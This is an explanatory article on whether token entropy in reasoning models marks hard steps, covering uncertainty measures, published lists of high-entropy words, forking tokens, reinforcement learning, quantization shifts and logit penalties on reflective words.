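# Does Token Uncertainty in Reasoning Models Mark the Hard Steps?

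## What token uncertainty is and what counts as a hard step

A language model writes text in small units called tokens. Before it writes each one, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. At some points nearly all the probability falls on one token, and at others several tokens share it. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out long working before it answers, and it can pass thousands of such points on a single problem. Many researchers treat the points where the probability is widely shared as the places where the real deliberation happens. That is a claim about which steps are hard, and people use "hard" to mean several things.

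Take an invented problem. A theater has 17 rows of 24 seats, except that the front row has 6 fewer. How many seats are there? A reasoning model might write:

> Suppose every row has 24 seats. Then there are 17 × 24 = 408 seats. Wait, the front row has 6 fewer, so the answer is 402.

Most people would slow down at the multiplication. The model's uncertainty may well be close to zero at every digit there and much higher at "Suppose" and "Wait". That would fit the word lists in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025). But "Assume" or "Let" would have led to the same result as "Suppose", whereas a wrong digit in 408 would probably have made the answer wrong. Without "Wait" or something equivalent, the working might have ended at 408.

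Most of the evidence on these questions comes from open-weight models with roughly 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Anyone can inspect the internal numbers of these models. The tasks are mostly mathematics and science questions, and results may differ for larger models and other kinds of work.

### How a reasoning model writes

A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a group of digits or a symbol. At each position in the text, the network computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which often has more than 100,000 tokens. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. A sampling program then draws one token according to those probabilities and appends it to the text. The network runs again on the longer text, so every later prediction depends on the token drawn.

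The temperature setting controls how often the program picks less likely tokens. The program divides all the logits by the temperature before it applies softmax, so a value below 1 sharpens the distribution and a value above 1 flattens it. Four tokens with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 at temperature 1 have probabilities of about 0.49, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 at temperature 0.6. In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026) used a temperature of 0.6, a common choice for reasoning models, and sampled only from the most probable tokens that together held 95% of the probability.

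Models learn to produce their long working, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, in large part through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make rewarded attempts more probable. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an openly documented training recipe, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for the version in which a program checks the answer, replacing a second network, called a reward model, that scores answers. Mathematics suits this method because a program can compare the final number with the known one. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model this way, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*.

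Group relative policy optimization, a widely used algorithm, has the model make a group of attempts at each question. It scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from that attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If 3 of 15 attempts succeed, the average is 0.2 and the standard deviation 0.4, so each success scores +2 and each failure −0.5. If all 15 fail, the group provides no training signal.

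The grade applies to a whole attempt, so every token in a successful trace shares the credit, including those in detours and dead ends. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed DeepSeek's paper, told Science News that it is therefore strange to conclude that the model learned something about the process. DeepSeek, however, reported that "wait" became more frequent during training and took this as a sign of emerging self-reflection. Because the reward doesn't label any step as hard, researchers have to measure whether uncertain tokens coincide with hard steps.

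### Measuring how spread out a prediction is

The usual measure is entropy. For a position where the possible next tokens have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. The natural logarithm gives a result in units called nats. Zero means complete certainty.

Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.97, another 0.02 and a third 0.01. The three terms in the entropy sum are about 0.030, 0.078 and 0.046, so the entropy is about 0.15 nats. With four tokens at 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the terms are about 0.367, 0.361, 0.322 and 0.230, and the entropy is about 1.28 nats. Raising *e* to the power of the entropy gives a rough count of the tokens the model is choosing between, which is 1.2 in the first case and 3.6 in the second. An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69 nats. Wang and colleagues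 found that a fifth of the tokens in traces from Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model made by Alibaba, had an entropy above 0.672 nats. A position in the top fifth may therefore involve little more than an even choice between two tokens.

Several other measures summarize the same distribution:

- **Maximum probability** is the probability of the likeliest token. It takes no account of how the rest is shared out. A leading token at 0.4 may face three rivals, as above, or sixty rivals at 0.01 each, in which case the entropy is 3.13 nats instead of 1.28.
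- **The logit gap** is the difference between the logit of the likeliest token and that of a lower-ranked one. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, mainly used the gap between the first and the twentieth.
- **KL divergence** measures how far one distribution, p, is from another, q. It is the sum of p ln(p/q) over all tokens, and it is zero when the two are identical. Lotfi and colleagues used it to compare a model with a compressed copy of itself, which offers a second way to find shaky predictions: disturb the model and see which ones move.
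- **Self-certainty**, which Kang, Zhao and Song (2025) introduced in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, is the KL divergence from a uniform distribution, where every token is equally likely, to the model's prediction. A higher value means a more peaked prediction.

Entropy weights each token's contribution by its probability, so a very unlikely token adds almost nothing. Self-certainty instead gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, so the many improbable tokens have a large influence on it. The table applies the measures to the two worked cases, assuming the vocabulary contains only the tokens listed.

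| Measure | 0.97, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy (nats) | 0.15 | 1.28 |
| Maximum probability | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Logit gap, first to second token | 3.88 | 0.29 |
| Self-certainty | 1.75 | 0.12 |

Entropy values from different papers are not always comparable, because papers calculate entropy differently. Wang and colleagues used the full vocabulary at temperature 1. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) kept the 20 most likely tokens and rescaled their probabilities to add up to one, while Zhou and colleagues kept 20 without rescaling. Temperature also changes the value if it is included in the formula. At temperature 0.6, the four-token case above has an entropy of 1.15 nats, although the model is the same.

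All of these measures describe the whole prediction. They differ from the probability of the token that the program drew, a distinction that *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026) makes in separate definitions. In the first worked case, the program will draw the 0.01-probability token one time in a hundred. That token is very surprising, but the entropy at its position is still only 0.15 nats.

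### Uncertainty belongs to a position

The model computes its probabilities before the program draws a token, so calling "wait" an uncertain word is convenient but strictly wrong. In the theater example, the entropy at "Wait" is calculated from the probabilities of all the tokens that could have followed "408 seats." If the program had drawn "But" instead, "But" would have had the same entropy. Wang and colleagues state explicitly that entropy depends on the distribution at a position and that the same token can have a different entropy elsewhere.

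Token uncertainty can differ greatly between two uses of the same word. After "Wait,", the model might continue with "the", "I", "that" or "we", so uncertainty is high there. In "multiply the number of rows by the number of seats", the second "the" has almost no likely alternatives.

Published lists of uncertain words therefore summarize entropy over many positions, and the method of summary affects which words rank highest. Wang and colleagues averaged the entropy of each token that appeared more than 100 times in a sample of over a million tokens. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) instead counted how often each token appeared in high-entropy stretches. It took the 5% of positions with the highest entropy in each trace, kept only stretches where most tokens in a five-token window passed that cut-off, and listed the most frequent tokens there. Suppose "so" appears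 10,000 times in a sample, 1,000 of them at high-entropy positions, and "unless" appears 150 times, 120 of them at such positions. A count would rank "so" much higher, but an average would probably favor "unless". Neither list gives the entropy of any single occurrence, and a word that averages 1 nat may be near 0 half the time and near 2 the other half.

A word can take up several tokens. The first token largely determines the word, and the later ones mostly complete its spelling. Zhou and colleagues found higher average certainty at the later tokens in all five models they examined. A long technical term can therefore contain one uncertain token followed by several that the model is nearly certain of.

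### Four meanings of "hard step"

A step may be hard in the sense that many continuations are open, which entropy measures directly. Entropy does not measure whether those continuations differ in ways that matter. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes confidence about the next token, which entropy captures, from uncertainty about the answer. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) calls token entropy "locally blind" because a model can keep its entropy high by varying among plausible tokens that all lead to invalid reasoning. High entropy can also have different causes. The model may have reached a real choice between methods, or it may have had too little training on that kind of problem. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection* reviewed work on shortening reasoning traces and found no consensus about which of these causes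 high entropy reflects.

In a second sense, a step is hard if a mistake is likely there. Testing this requires someone to judge whether each step is correct. *InfoDensity* (2026) used ProcessBench, a set of mathematical solutions in which people marked each step as correct or incorrect. In each faulty solution, it discarded everything after the first incorrect step, because an early error can disturb the model's later predictions. Researchers can then check whether uncertainty was higher at first errors than at correct steps.

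Labels on final answers are easier to get, but they can make a certainty score look more informative than it is, as Zhou and colleagues illustrate with two imaginary questions. A model answers each question ten times. On the easy question, nine answers are right, and all ten receive a certainty score of one. On the difficult question, one answer is right, and all ten receive a score of zero. Across all twenty answers, the score has an excellent AUROC of 0.9. AUROC is the chance that the score ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, with ties counting half. Within either question it is 0.5, no better than guessing. The score separates easy questions from difficult ones but contains no information about which answers to a question are wrong, let alone which steps.

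A model can make a mistake and still reach the right answer if later steps repair it. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) notes that correct traces can contain flawed steps, and that in a long trace with revisions, a step-by-step checker can flag a different step from the one that makes the answer wrong. The paper places the failure at the first point where the trace's estimated chance of still succeeding falls to 0.1 or below. This criterion is based on consequences, so it fits a third sense of "hard", in which a step is hard, or at least critical, if the answer depends on it.

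The test here is to change the step and let the model finish again. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, did this with GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model. At each token of one response, they substituted each reasonably probable alternative and had the model complete the text many times from there. The tally of final answers shows where the outcome shifts. On one trivia question, the completions favored the right name, Robin Tunney, until token 34, then abruptly shifted to a wrong one, Mia Sara. The researchers expected most of the likely substitutions to change only the wording, but some changed the outcome, even at unlikely places such as punctuation marks.

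They called the tokens that altered the outcome "forking tokens". Wang and colleagues later used the same name for tokens at high-entropy positions, whether or not replacing them would affect the answer, and much of the work on entropy now follows that usage. The two definitions cover the same tokens only if the high-entropy tokens are also the ones that alter the outcome, which is still in dispute.

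Resampling takes a lot of compute, and estimates from few samples are unreliable. If half of all continuations from some point end in answer A, an estimate of that share from 20 samples will typically be off by about 11 percentage points, and one from 200 samples by about 3.5. Many apparent turning points are just this noise. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) used 1.77 billion generated tokens to study two 8-billion-parameter models on 100 multiple-choice questions. With hundreds of samples per position, the mix of final answers stayed flat or drifted slowly almost everywhere and jumped at a few points. The reasoning model's traces were so long that the study resampled only at each sentence, so the results can't show which token a jump occurred at.

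The choice of replacement also matters. *Thought Anchors* (2025), which works with whole sentences, points out that resampling a sentence reveals little about its importance if the new sentence only rephrases the original. In the theater example, replacing "Wait" with "But" would probably leave the answer at 402, while replacing it with "Therefore" might change it to 408. To tell whether the answer depends on "Wait", we need to know which alternatives the model had and how probable each one was.

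In the fourth, everyday sense, a step is hard if a person would need longer there, so measuring it requires timing people. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared people's average reaction time on each item with the number of reasoning tokens a model wrote for it. The items called for abductive reasoning, the search for the best explanation of some facts. Longer items take longer to read, and length alone correlated with reaction time at 0.669, so the analysis first removed the effect of length. MIT News reported in November 2025 on a similar comparison, in which the kinds of problems that took people longest also required the most processing from reasoning models. Both comparisons measured effort over whole problems. A trace can grow longer on difficult problems while its most uncertain tokens fall where no reader would pause, so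 finding out whether people slow down at "408" or at "Wait" requires timing them at individual points in the working.

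## Which words carry the most uncertainty in reasoning traces

Timing people at individual points in a trace is laborious, but computing a model's entropy there takes no human judgment, and researchers have done it for tens of millions of tokens. Much of this work follows the analysis that Wang and colleagues published in June 2025. They had Qwen3-8B write out long working for each of the 60 problems in the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. They sampled at temperature 1 and recorded the entropy at more than a million token positions.

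### Most tokens are nearly certain

Entropy was below 0.01 nats at 50.64% of positions, meaning the earlier tokens almost determined the next one. If only two tokens were possible at such a position, the model would sample the less likely one less than once in 750 tries. Entropy was above 0.672 nats at 20% of positions.

Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring*, found a similar imbalance in 45.9 million tokens. The tokens came from three models, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, that DeepSeek distilled from its larger R1 model by training Qwen models on R1's output. When the researchers sorted the tokens by entropy and split them into 100 equal groups, the 60 groups with the lowest entropy contributed almost nothing to the total.

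Guan and colleagues conclude from this that the average entropy of a passage can be used in place of a count of its transition words, such as "wait" and "but". Their method cuts a trace short when the recent average rises well above the average so far. The imbalance alone doesn't justify using the average this way, because a passage would also have a high average if its uncertain tokens were numbers or variable names. The method therefore depends on which tokens have the highest entropy.

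The entropy at which the top fifth begins varies with the model and the task. In *ReSET*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) put it at 0.65 nats for DeepSeek's distilled 14-billion-parameter model and 0.49 for Qwen3-14B, with three other models in between. If two tokens share all the probability, 0.65 nats corresponds to a split of about 65 to 35, and 0.49 to about 81 to 19. For Qwen3-8B they got 0.55, well below the 0.672 that Wang and colleagues found for the same model, but *ReSET* used answers to only five problems from a different collection. Because the top fifth is defined by rank within a sample, a token can enter or leave it without any change in the model's prediction.

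### The words at the two ends

Wang and colleagues listed the 100 tokens with the highest average entropy and the 100 with the lowest. Many of the highest-entropy tokens are connectives that mark a contrast ("however", "unless"), a next step ("thus", "also") or a cause ("since", "because"). The high-entropy list also includes the reflective word "wait" and analysis cues such as "suppose", "assume", "given" and "define". The lowest-entropy tokens are mostly word endings, fragments of program code and parts of mathematical expressions.

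The researchers think the high-entropy words link one part of the reasoning to the next, and the low-entropy tokens complete a part already under way. Most other tokens do some of both. They call the high-entropy tokens "forks", but the word lists alone can't show that choosing a different token would have led to different reasoning, so they also ran experiments with temperature and training.

Nearly all the high-uncertainty words the paper names can open a sentence or a clause. Grammar allows many words after a clause ends, because no unfinished phrase limits the choice. Once a word has begun, far fewer endings are possible. Some of the ranking could therefore come from sentence structure, whatever the subject.

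Models without special training in long reasoning show a similar pattern. *Partial Reasoning in Language Models* (da Luz, Brandão and colleagues, 2026) studied three such models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Among the tokens with the highest average entropy were "For", "Given", "Since", "First" and "According", whose capital letters show that they began sentences. The paper illustrates the pattern with SVAMP, a set of short arithmetic word problems, and names no reflective words, perhaps because short solutions rarely contain any.

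da Luz and colleagues interpret the peaks as hesitation, and compare them to the moment when a person switches from quick intuition to slow analysis. The comparison is loose. An ordinary language model passes every token through the same layers, whether its prediction turns out to be certain or not. Nothing in the measurement shows extra processing at "Given".

Lee and colleagues repeated the averaging on more than 1.5 million tokens that DeepSeek's distilled 14-billion-parameter model produced on 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024. They kept only tokens that appeared at least 1,000 times. Digits and operators had low entropy, and words at points where the text could continue in several ways had high entropy, so the broad division holds for a second model and a stricter frequency filter. It also seems to hold when the answer is wrong. *HTPO* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the high-entropy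 tokens in wrong answers as typically connecting or transition words, so high uncertainty at such a word doesn't show that the reasoning has failed.

A word's entropy depends on the passage it appears in as well as on the word itself. Lee and colleagues split traces into steps at blank lines and averaged the entropy within each step. In one trace, step 45 averaged 0.3 nats and step 70 averaged 0.9. Tokens that are usually certain and tokens that are usually uncertain both had higher entropy in the uncertain steps, where even a digit could pass the top-fifth cut-off. Connectives raise a step's average, but a larger share of them can't fully explain this difference.

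### Different rankings produce different lists

Lists that count how often each word appears at uncertain positions look different from these lists of averages.

*Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* examined DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model on the 500 competition problems in MATH-500. The most frequent tokens in the model's high-entropy stretches included the hedges "maybe", "perhaps" and "seems", and self-correction words such as "wait", "check" and "hold". The paper's examples do not include analysis cues such as "suppose" and "define".

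The paper's requirement that uncertain tokens fill most of a five-token window may explain part of this. If the most uncertain 5% of tokens were scattered at random, only about one window in 860 would qualify, so the rule favors places where uncertainty lasts for several tokens. It would drop a lone uncertain "since" followed by a predictable clause, but keep a "maybe" in the middle of a run of uncertain tokens.

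In *Self-Reflective Generation at Test Time*, Mu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a monitor that tracks entropy as the model writes and adjusts the prediction wherever the entropy jumps. By default, the cut-off is the average of the previous 25 entropies plus four times their standard deviation, so the monitor mostly catches isolated peaks. The cut-off is 0.9 nats in a passage with an average of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, but 3.6 nats in one with an average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.7. A "maybe" at 1.5 nats would set off the monitor in the first passage but not in the second.

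Mu and colleagues ran the monitor on two distilled DeepSeek models, using MATH-500 and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The tokens it flagged most often were mainly function words and connectives, including "the", "so", "but" and "that", followed in their list by "perhaps", "maybe", "let", "if" and "for". They take this as a sign that the monitor flags the points that guide the reasoning. "The" fits that description poorly, because it is so common in English that it can top a count even if only a small share of its uses are uncertain.

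The paper's description of its list is also ambiguous. The list contains tokens "whose next-token uncertainty exceeds an adaptive threshold", which could mean the tokens written at the uncertain positions, as is the usual convention, or the tokens just before them. The difference is large for "the", because the noun after an article is often much harder to predict than the article.

A third way to rank words is by total contribution, a word's average entropy multiplied by the number of times it appears. The invented figures below, for a sample of a million tokens, show how much the three rankings can differ.

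| Token | Occurrences | Average entropy (nats) | Positions in the top fifth | Total entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unless | 150 | 2.0 | 140 | 300 |
| wait | 3,000 | 1.4 | 2,600 | 4,200 |
| the | 40,000 | 0.3 | 6,000 | 12,000 |
| = | 60,000 | 0.1 | 2,400 | 6,000 |

"Unless" ranks first by average uncertainty, and "the" ranks third. "The" ranks first by number of high-uncertainty occurrences, followed by "wait". The equals sign overtakes "wait" when uncertainty is summed over all occurrences, although its uncertainty is nearly always low. The ranking also depends on how often a word must occur to be included. "Unless" would meet Wang and colleagues' minimum of 100 occurrences but not Lee and colleagues' minimum of 1,000.

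Rare words also have less reliable averages. If a word's entropy has a standard deviation of 1 nat, its average over 100 occurrences has a standard error of about 0.1 nats. The error will be larger if most of those occurrences come from a few problems, which can easily happen in a sample of 60 questions.

The word list from Guan and colleagues shows the most frequent words at the 20% of positions with the highest entropy. They describe the list in terms of contribution, but a single position's contribution is just its entropy. They kept only complete English words, so readers can't see how often digits, operators and pieces of words occur at those positions. The list therefore supports the claim that transition words are prominent among the uncertain words, but gives less support to the claim that they dominate the uncertain tokens.

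The average uncertainty of "unless" shows whether the word usually appears at an open choice. A count is more useful for predicting where a monitor will intervene. The claim that reflective words and connectives carry most of a trace's uncertainty is about totals, and none of the word lists above ranks words by their total uncertainty.

### The case that stock phrases are predictable

In *Shorthand for Thought*, Zhao, Land and colleagues (2026) reach a seemingly opposite conclusion. They divide a reasoning trace into "structural" and "organic" tokens. Structural tokens form recurring phrases that organize the work, such as "Wait, hold on", "let us verify" and "Let me try". Organic tokens make up the problem-specific content, including expressions, variables and intermediate results. They report that structural tokens have low entropy and organic tokens have higher entropy.

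Zhao and colleagues present this as the same split between confident and uncertain tokens that Wang and colleagues observed, but "wait" has moved to the confident side and parts of formulas have moved to the uncertain side. Some of the disagreement comes from the definitions. Zhao and colleagues class backtracking cues and changes of strategy as structural, but they class changes in the direction of reasoning as organic, so a word that marks such a change could fall into either class.

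They wanted to shorten traces by giving a model single tokens for phrases it writes often. To find the phrases, they used byte pair encoding, an algorithm that repeatedly joins the most frequent pair of neighboring tokens into one unit. Tokenizers normally apply it within words, but here it could join tokens across spaces. A filter allowed only four patterns: phrases that begin with a capital letter, continuations that begin with a comma, punctuation followed by a line break, and single digits after a space. The researchers kept the 250 most frequent units. They then measured entropy with QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, on 10,000 traces containing 115 million tokens. The 250 phrases covered 15.2% of the positions.

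Both accounts could be true. Whether the model will write "Wait" may be hard to predict, but once it has, "hold on" may follow almost automatically. "Wait" would then have high average uncertainty, while the phrase as a whole would be fairly predictable. If this is right, the first tokens of phrases should be clearly more uncertain than the surrounding text, and the later tokens clearly less uncertain.

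Zhao and colleagues report the figures needed to check this. They also repeated the measurement on a smaller sample of 22.9 million tokens, first with QwQ-32B and then with Qwen3-30B-A3B, which had not written the traces. The table shows their averages, converted from bits to nats.

| Position | QwQ-32B, full sample | QwQ-32B, smaller sample | Qwen3-30B-A3B, smaller sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token of a phrase | 0.77 | 0.78 | 1.02 |
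| Later tokens of a phrase | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| All other text | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1.37 |

The first tokens are more uncertain on average than the later ones, but only by 0.06 nats in the full sample. They are also less uncertain on average than other text, which is the opposite of what the explanation predicts.

In the longest phrases, the entropy of the later tokens was 79% below that of other text, compared with 33% in the shortest. Phrases of length three were an exception, with later tokens about 5% more uncertain than other text. The authors suggest that these phrases contain many of the transition words that Wang and colleagues identified.

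However, the averages are a poor test of what happens at "Wait", because few of the 250 phrases resemble "Wait, hold on". Only 16 are backtracking phrases and 12 are hedges, while 36 are single digits or letters. The largest category, with 124 phrases, consists mainly of a comma and the word after it, as in ", so" and ", which". In ", so", the comma is the first token and "so" is a later token. A connective can therefore raise the average for later tokens, which are supposedly predictable.

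The "other text" category is also mixed. It includes all the mathematics, along with any "However" or "Since" that didn't belong to a frequent phrase. The measurement doesn't separate these, so the category's higher average doesn't show that mathematical expressions and results are more uncertain than connectives. Selection also affects the comparison, because the algorithm joins tokens that often follow one another, and those continuations tend to be predictable. A "Wait" followed by unusual words is more likely to count as other text.

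The two studies also differ in their overall level of uncertainty. The full sample in *Shorthand for Thought* averages about 0.86 nats across all positions. The distribution that Wang and colleagues found could reach that average only if its top fifth averaged at least 3.3 nats, equivalent to an even choice among 27 tokens. *Shorthand for Thought* uses a different model, and its traces include programming and science as well as mathematics. Either difference could contribute to the gap.

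It is therefore plausible that long reflective phrases start uncertainly and then become predictable, but the published averages do not support this as a general pattern. A better test would skip the leading commas, report each type of phrase separately, and compare each type with mathematical content alone.

### Much of the pattern predates reward training

If models learned through reinforcement learning to be uncertain at important steps, the positions where they are uncertain should change during that training. Wang and colleagues checked this with Qwen3-14B. They took the base model, which had only learned from large amounts of text, and trained it with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems for 1,360 steps. The final model then wrote 16 answers to each question in six mathematics benchmarks. The researchers fed these answers to the base model and to versions saved during training,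 and marked the 20% of positions where each model had the highest entropy.

The base model and the final model agreed on 86.67% of these positions. In a stretch of 1,000 tokens, each model would have 200 such positions, and about 173 would be the same. Two random selections of 200 would share about 40. Agreement with the base model was 98.70% after 112 training steps, about 93% between steps 160 and 800, and about 87% by step 864.

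The pattern of high- and low-entropy positions was mostly in place before reinforcement learning, which mainly changed the amount of entropy at each position. Entropy tended to rise most where it was already high and changed little where it was low.

Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. In that text, most tokens have to fit familiar wording, and only a few could easily vary. The high averages for "Given" and "Since" in models without long-reasoning training also support this explanation. *Shorthand for Thought* provides weaker evidence. Its two models' entropies on the same tokens had correlations of 0.77 to 0.84, but both models belong to the Qwen family and may share much of their training.

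This makes it less likely that high entropy at a connective is a difficulty signal the model learned from being rewarded for right answers. Much of that entropy may reflect the many ways people begin the next sentence of an argument. But uncertainty that comes from pretraining could still be relevant to reasoning. Pretraining text can include worked solutions, and a model could learn from them where solutions tend to diverge.

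The overlap figure also has two limits. First, it counts positions but doesn't show which words occupied them, so "wait" could be more common among the 27 new positions than among the 173 shared ones. Second, the base model was given text that the trained model had written. After several pages with frequent reconsideration, the base model may predict more of it, even if it would seldom have produced such a passage itself.

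## Which predictions change when the model is disturbed

Comparing two versions of a model on the same text, as Wang and colleagues did, can also show which predictions are easily disturbed. Researchers alter the model, or the text it has already read, and measure how much each prediction changes. This change and the spread that entropy measures are both forms of prediction variation.

Entropy does not show whether a prediction is stable. A model might keep splitting its probability evenly between "Suppose" and "Assume" under every small disturbance. It might also be almost certain of a digit, yet switch to another after a slight change to its weights.

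### Compressing the model

Lotfi and colleagues studied quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. Their full-precision models used 16 bits per weight. The most compressed versions used 3 bits, which allowed each weight only eight values on a scale shared with 127 other weights. They did not retrain the models afterwards, so any change in the predictions came from the compression.

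One study ran a full-precision model and its 3-bit copy on MATH-500 problems, giving both the same text at every position. It calculated the KL divergence between their next-token predictions at each position and assigned the value to the token the 3-bit copy drew. It then averaged these values for each token that appeared at least 50 times.

Words such as "Wait", "But", "Alternatively" and "maybe" had some of the largest average shifts. Mathematical and formatting tokens had the smallest, and nine of the ten digits are among the 50 least-shifted tokens. Lotfi and colleagues describe the most-shifted tokens as "thinking and branching tokens", but their full list of 50 also includes "verify", "compute", "sum" and "adding", and about a third of it is everyday words such as "the", "in" and "there". The compression therefore also disturbed predictions where the model introduced a calculation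 or simply continued a sentence.

The researchers assigned each shift to the token that the 3-bit copy drew, which favors tokens that compression made more likely. Suppose the full-precision model gives "So" a probability of 0.9 and "Wait" 0.1, while the 3-bit copy gives each 0.5. The KL divergence is 0.37 nats, and "Wait" receives that value half the time. If the full-precision model had drawn the token, "Wait" would have received it only a tenth of the time. Some of the high average for "Wait" may come from assigning shifts this way.

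The disturbance was also large in some models. In the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, 3-bit compression cut accuracy on MATH-500 from 85.6% to 47.0% and lengthened the average trace from about 5,200 tokens to 23,400. The 32-billion-parameter QwQ-32B lost only 1.2 percentage points on the same problems.

### Why large shifts and high entropy coincide

Ranking positions by the size of the shift gives nearly the same order as ranking them by the full-precision model's entropy (rank correlation 0.92).

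Much of this agreement follows from how softmax works. In the two earlier worked cases, adding 0.5 to the logit of the second most likely token moves the prediction with probabilities of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 by a KL divergence of 0.003 nats. The same change moves the prediction with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 by 0.028 nats, almost ten times as far. Lotfi and colleagues similarly explain that when the top two logits are close, a modest disturbance can change which token is most likely. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that two independent tests have found the same important steps.

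The compression study shows what happens when uncertain predictions change, which entropy can't measure. At positions in the top fifth for entropy, reflective words such as "Wait" were two to four times as likely as elsewhere to be among the model's 20 most probable tokens. A token in the top 20 can still have a very small probability, but a disturbance is more likely to make the model choose "Wait" at such a position than at one where the next token is almost certain.

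The traces also changed in that direction. The ratio of occurrences of the 50 most-shifted tokens to occurrences of the 50 least-shifted was 0.57 in full-precision traces and 1.15 in 3-bit traces. The most-shifted tokens include "the" and "compute" as well as "Wait", so the ratio is only a rough measure of hesitation.

Lotfi and colleagues used GPT-5 to sort the smallest model's wrong answers on MATH-500, after checking that its labels agreed with human ones more than 95% of the time on a subset. They counted an error as overthinking if the right answer appeared in the trace but was not the final answer. Overthinking accounted for 19 of 72 errors at full precision and 139 of 265 with 3-bit compression.

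One problem was to find the largest eight-digit number in base 2 and write it in base 10. The compressed model correctly reached 255, but then repeatedly raised the possibility that "eight-digit" meant something else, and never finished.

### Penalizing the words that moved

Lotfi and colleagues tested whether reflective words cause the extra length by making those words less likely. At every step, they subtracted a fixed penalty from the logits of 50 hand-picked tokens, including "Wait", "perhaps", "however" and "reconsider". A penalty of 1 cuts the odds of a penalized token relative to an unpenalized one to 37% of what they were. They tried penalties from 0.5 to 4.

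They compared this list with three others of equal size, using the smallest model, six kinds of compression and five problem sets. They also reversed the test by adding to the logits. The table shows averages over the compression settings and problem sets.

| Tokens changed | Trace length when penalized | Accuracy when penalized | Trace length when boosted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked reflective markers | 12–23% shorter | Steady or slightly higher | Up to 445% longer |
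| 50 most-shifted tokens | Shorter at weak penalties | Lower at strong penalties | 294% longer at a boost of 3 |
| 50 least-shifted tokens | Up to 41% longer | Up to 9.5 points lower | At most 10% longer |
| 50 random tokens | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged |

The first row is good evidence that reflective words affect trace length. It is weaker evidence about the shifts, because the hand-picked list and the most-shifted list share only five tokens, or eight ignoring leading spaces. The researchers deliberately left out words such as "so", which can help a model reach its conclusion.

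The result for the least-shifted tokens is also hard to interpret, because they include the marker that ends the reasoning, the marker that ends the whole text, and "boxed", part of the command that presents the final answer. A model that has trouble writing these will have trouble stopping, so the longer traces could come from these few tokens, with the digits and symbols contributing little.

The random list is a weak control. It contains tokens such as "goalie", "Emoji" and "REUTERS", which have almost no chance of appearing in a mathematics solution, so penalizing them should change almost nothing. Common words with similar entropy but no reflective meaning would be a better control.

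In the 1.5-billion-parameter model with 3-bit compression, the penalty reduced overthinking errors on MATH-500 from 139 to 58. Total errors fell less, from 265 to 194, because other errors rose from 126 to 136. Some traces that no longer abandoned a right answer may have failed in another way.

The penalty shortened traces by 4.1% to 28.0% across all five models under heavy compression, mostly with equal or better accuracy. For these results, the researchers picked the penalty strength that gave the best accuracy in each setting, which makes accuracy look higher than it would with a strength fixed in advance. The penalty also shortened traces from full-precision models by 5.6% to 10.0%, so the effect does not depend on compression. Other researchers have suppressed reflective words in different ways. Because this penalty applies at every position, we can't tell from these results whether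 the uncertain uses of "Wait" matter more than the predictable ones.

### Adding random noise to the weights

Compression makes one fixed change to a model. Researchers can also make random changes to produce many slightly different versions of the model, then check whether those versions agree. *TokUR* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used this idea to separate two sources of uncertainty.

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the text. If someone asks for the name of a city in the UK, many answers are right, and a model should spread probability across them however much it has learned. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's limited knowledge, and more training data could in principle reduce it.

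At each token, the method adds small random numbers to weights in the attention layers, the parts of the network that control which earlier tokens influence a prediction. It does this twice by default and compares the resulting predictions. The noise serves only to measure uncertainty, and the unaltered model still writes the text. The calculation has three steps:

1. Average the noisy predictions and take the entropy of the result. This is the total uncertainty.
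2. Take the entropy of each noisy prediction separately and average those values. This is the aleatoric part.
3. Subtract the second number from the first. The remainder is the epistemic part, and it equals the average KL divergence of the noisy predictions from their mean.

Suppose there are two possible tokens and two noisy copies of the model.

| Predictions of the two copies | Total (nats) | Aleatoric (nats) | Epistemic (nats) |
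|---|---|---|---|
| Both give 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| One gives 0.95 and 0.05, the other 0.05 and 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.49 |

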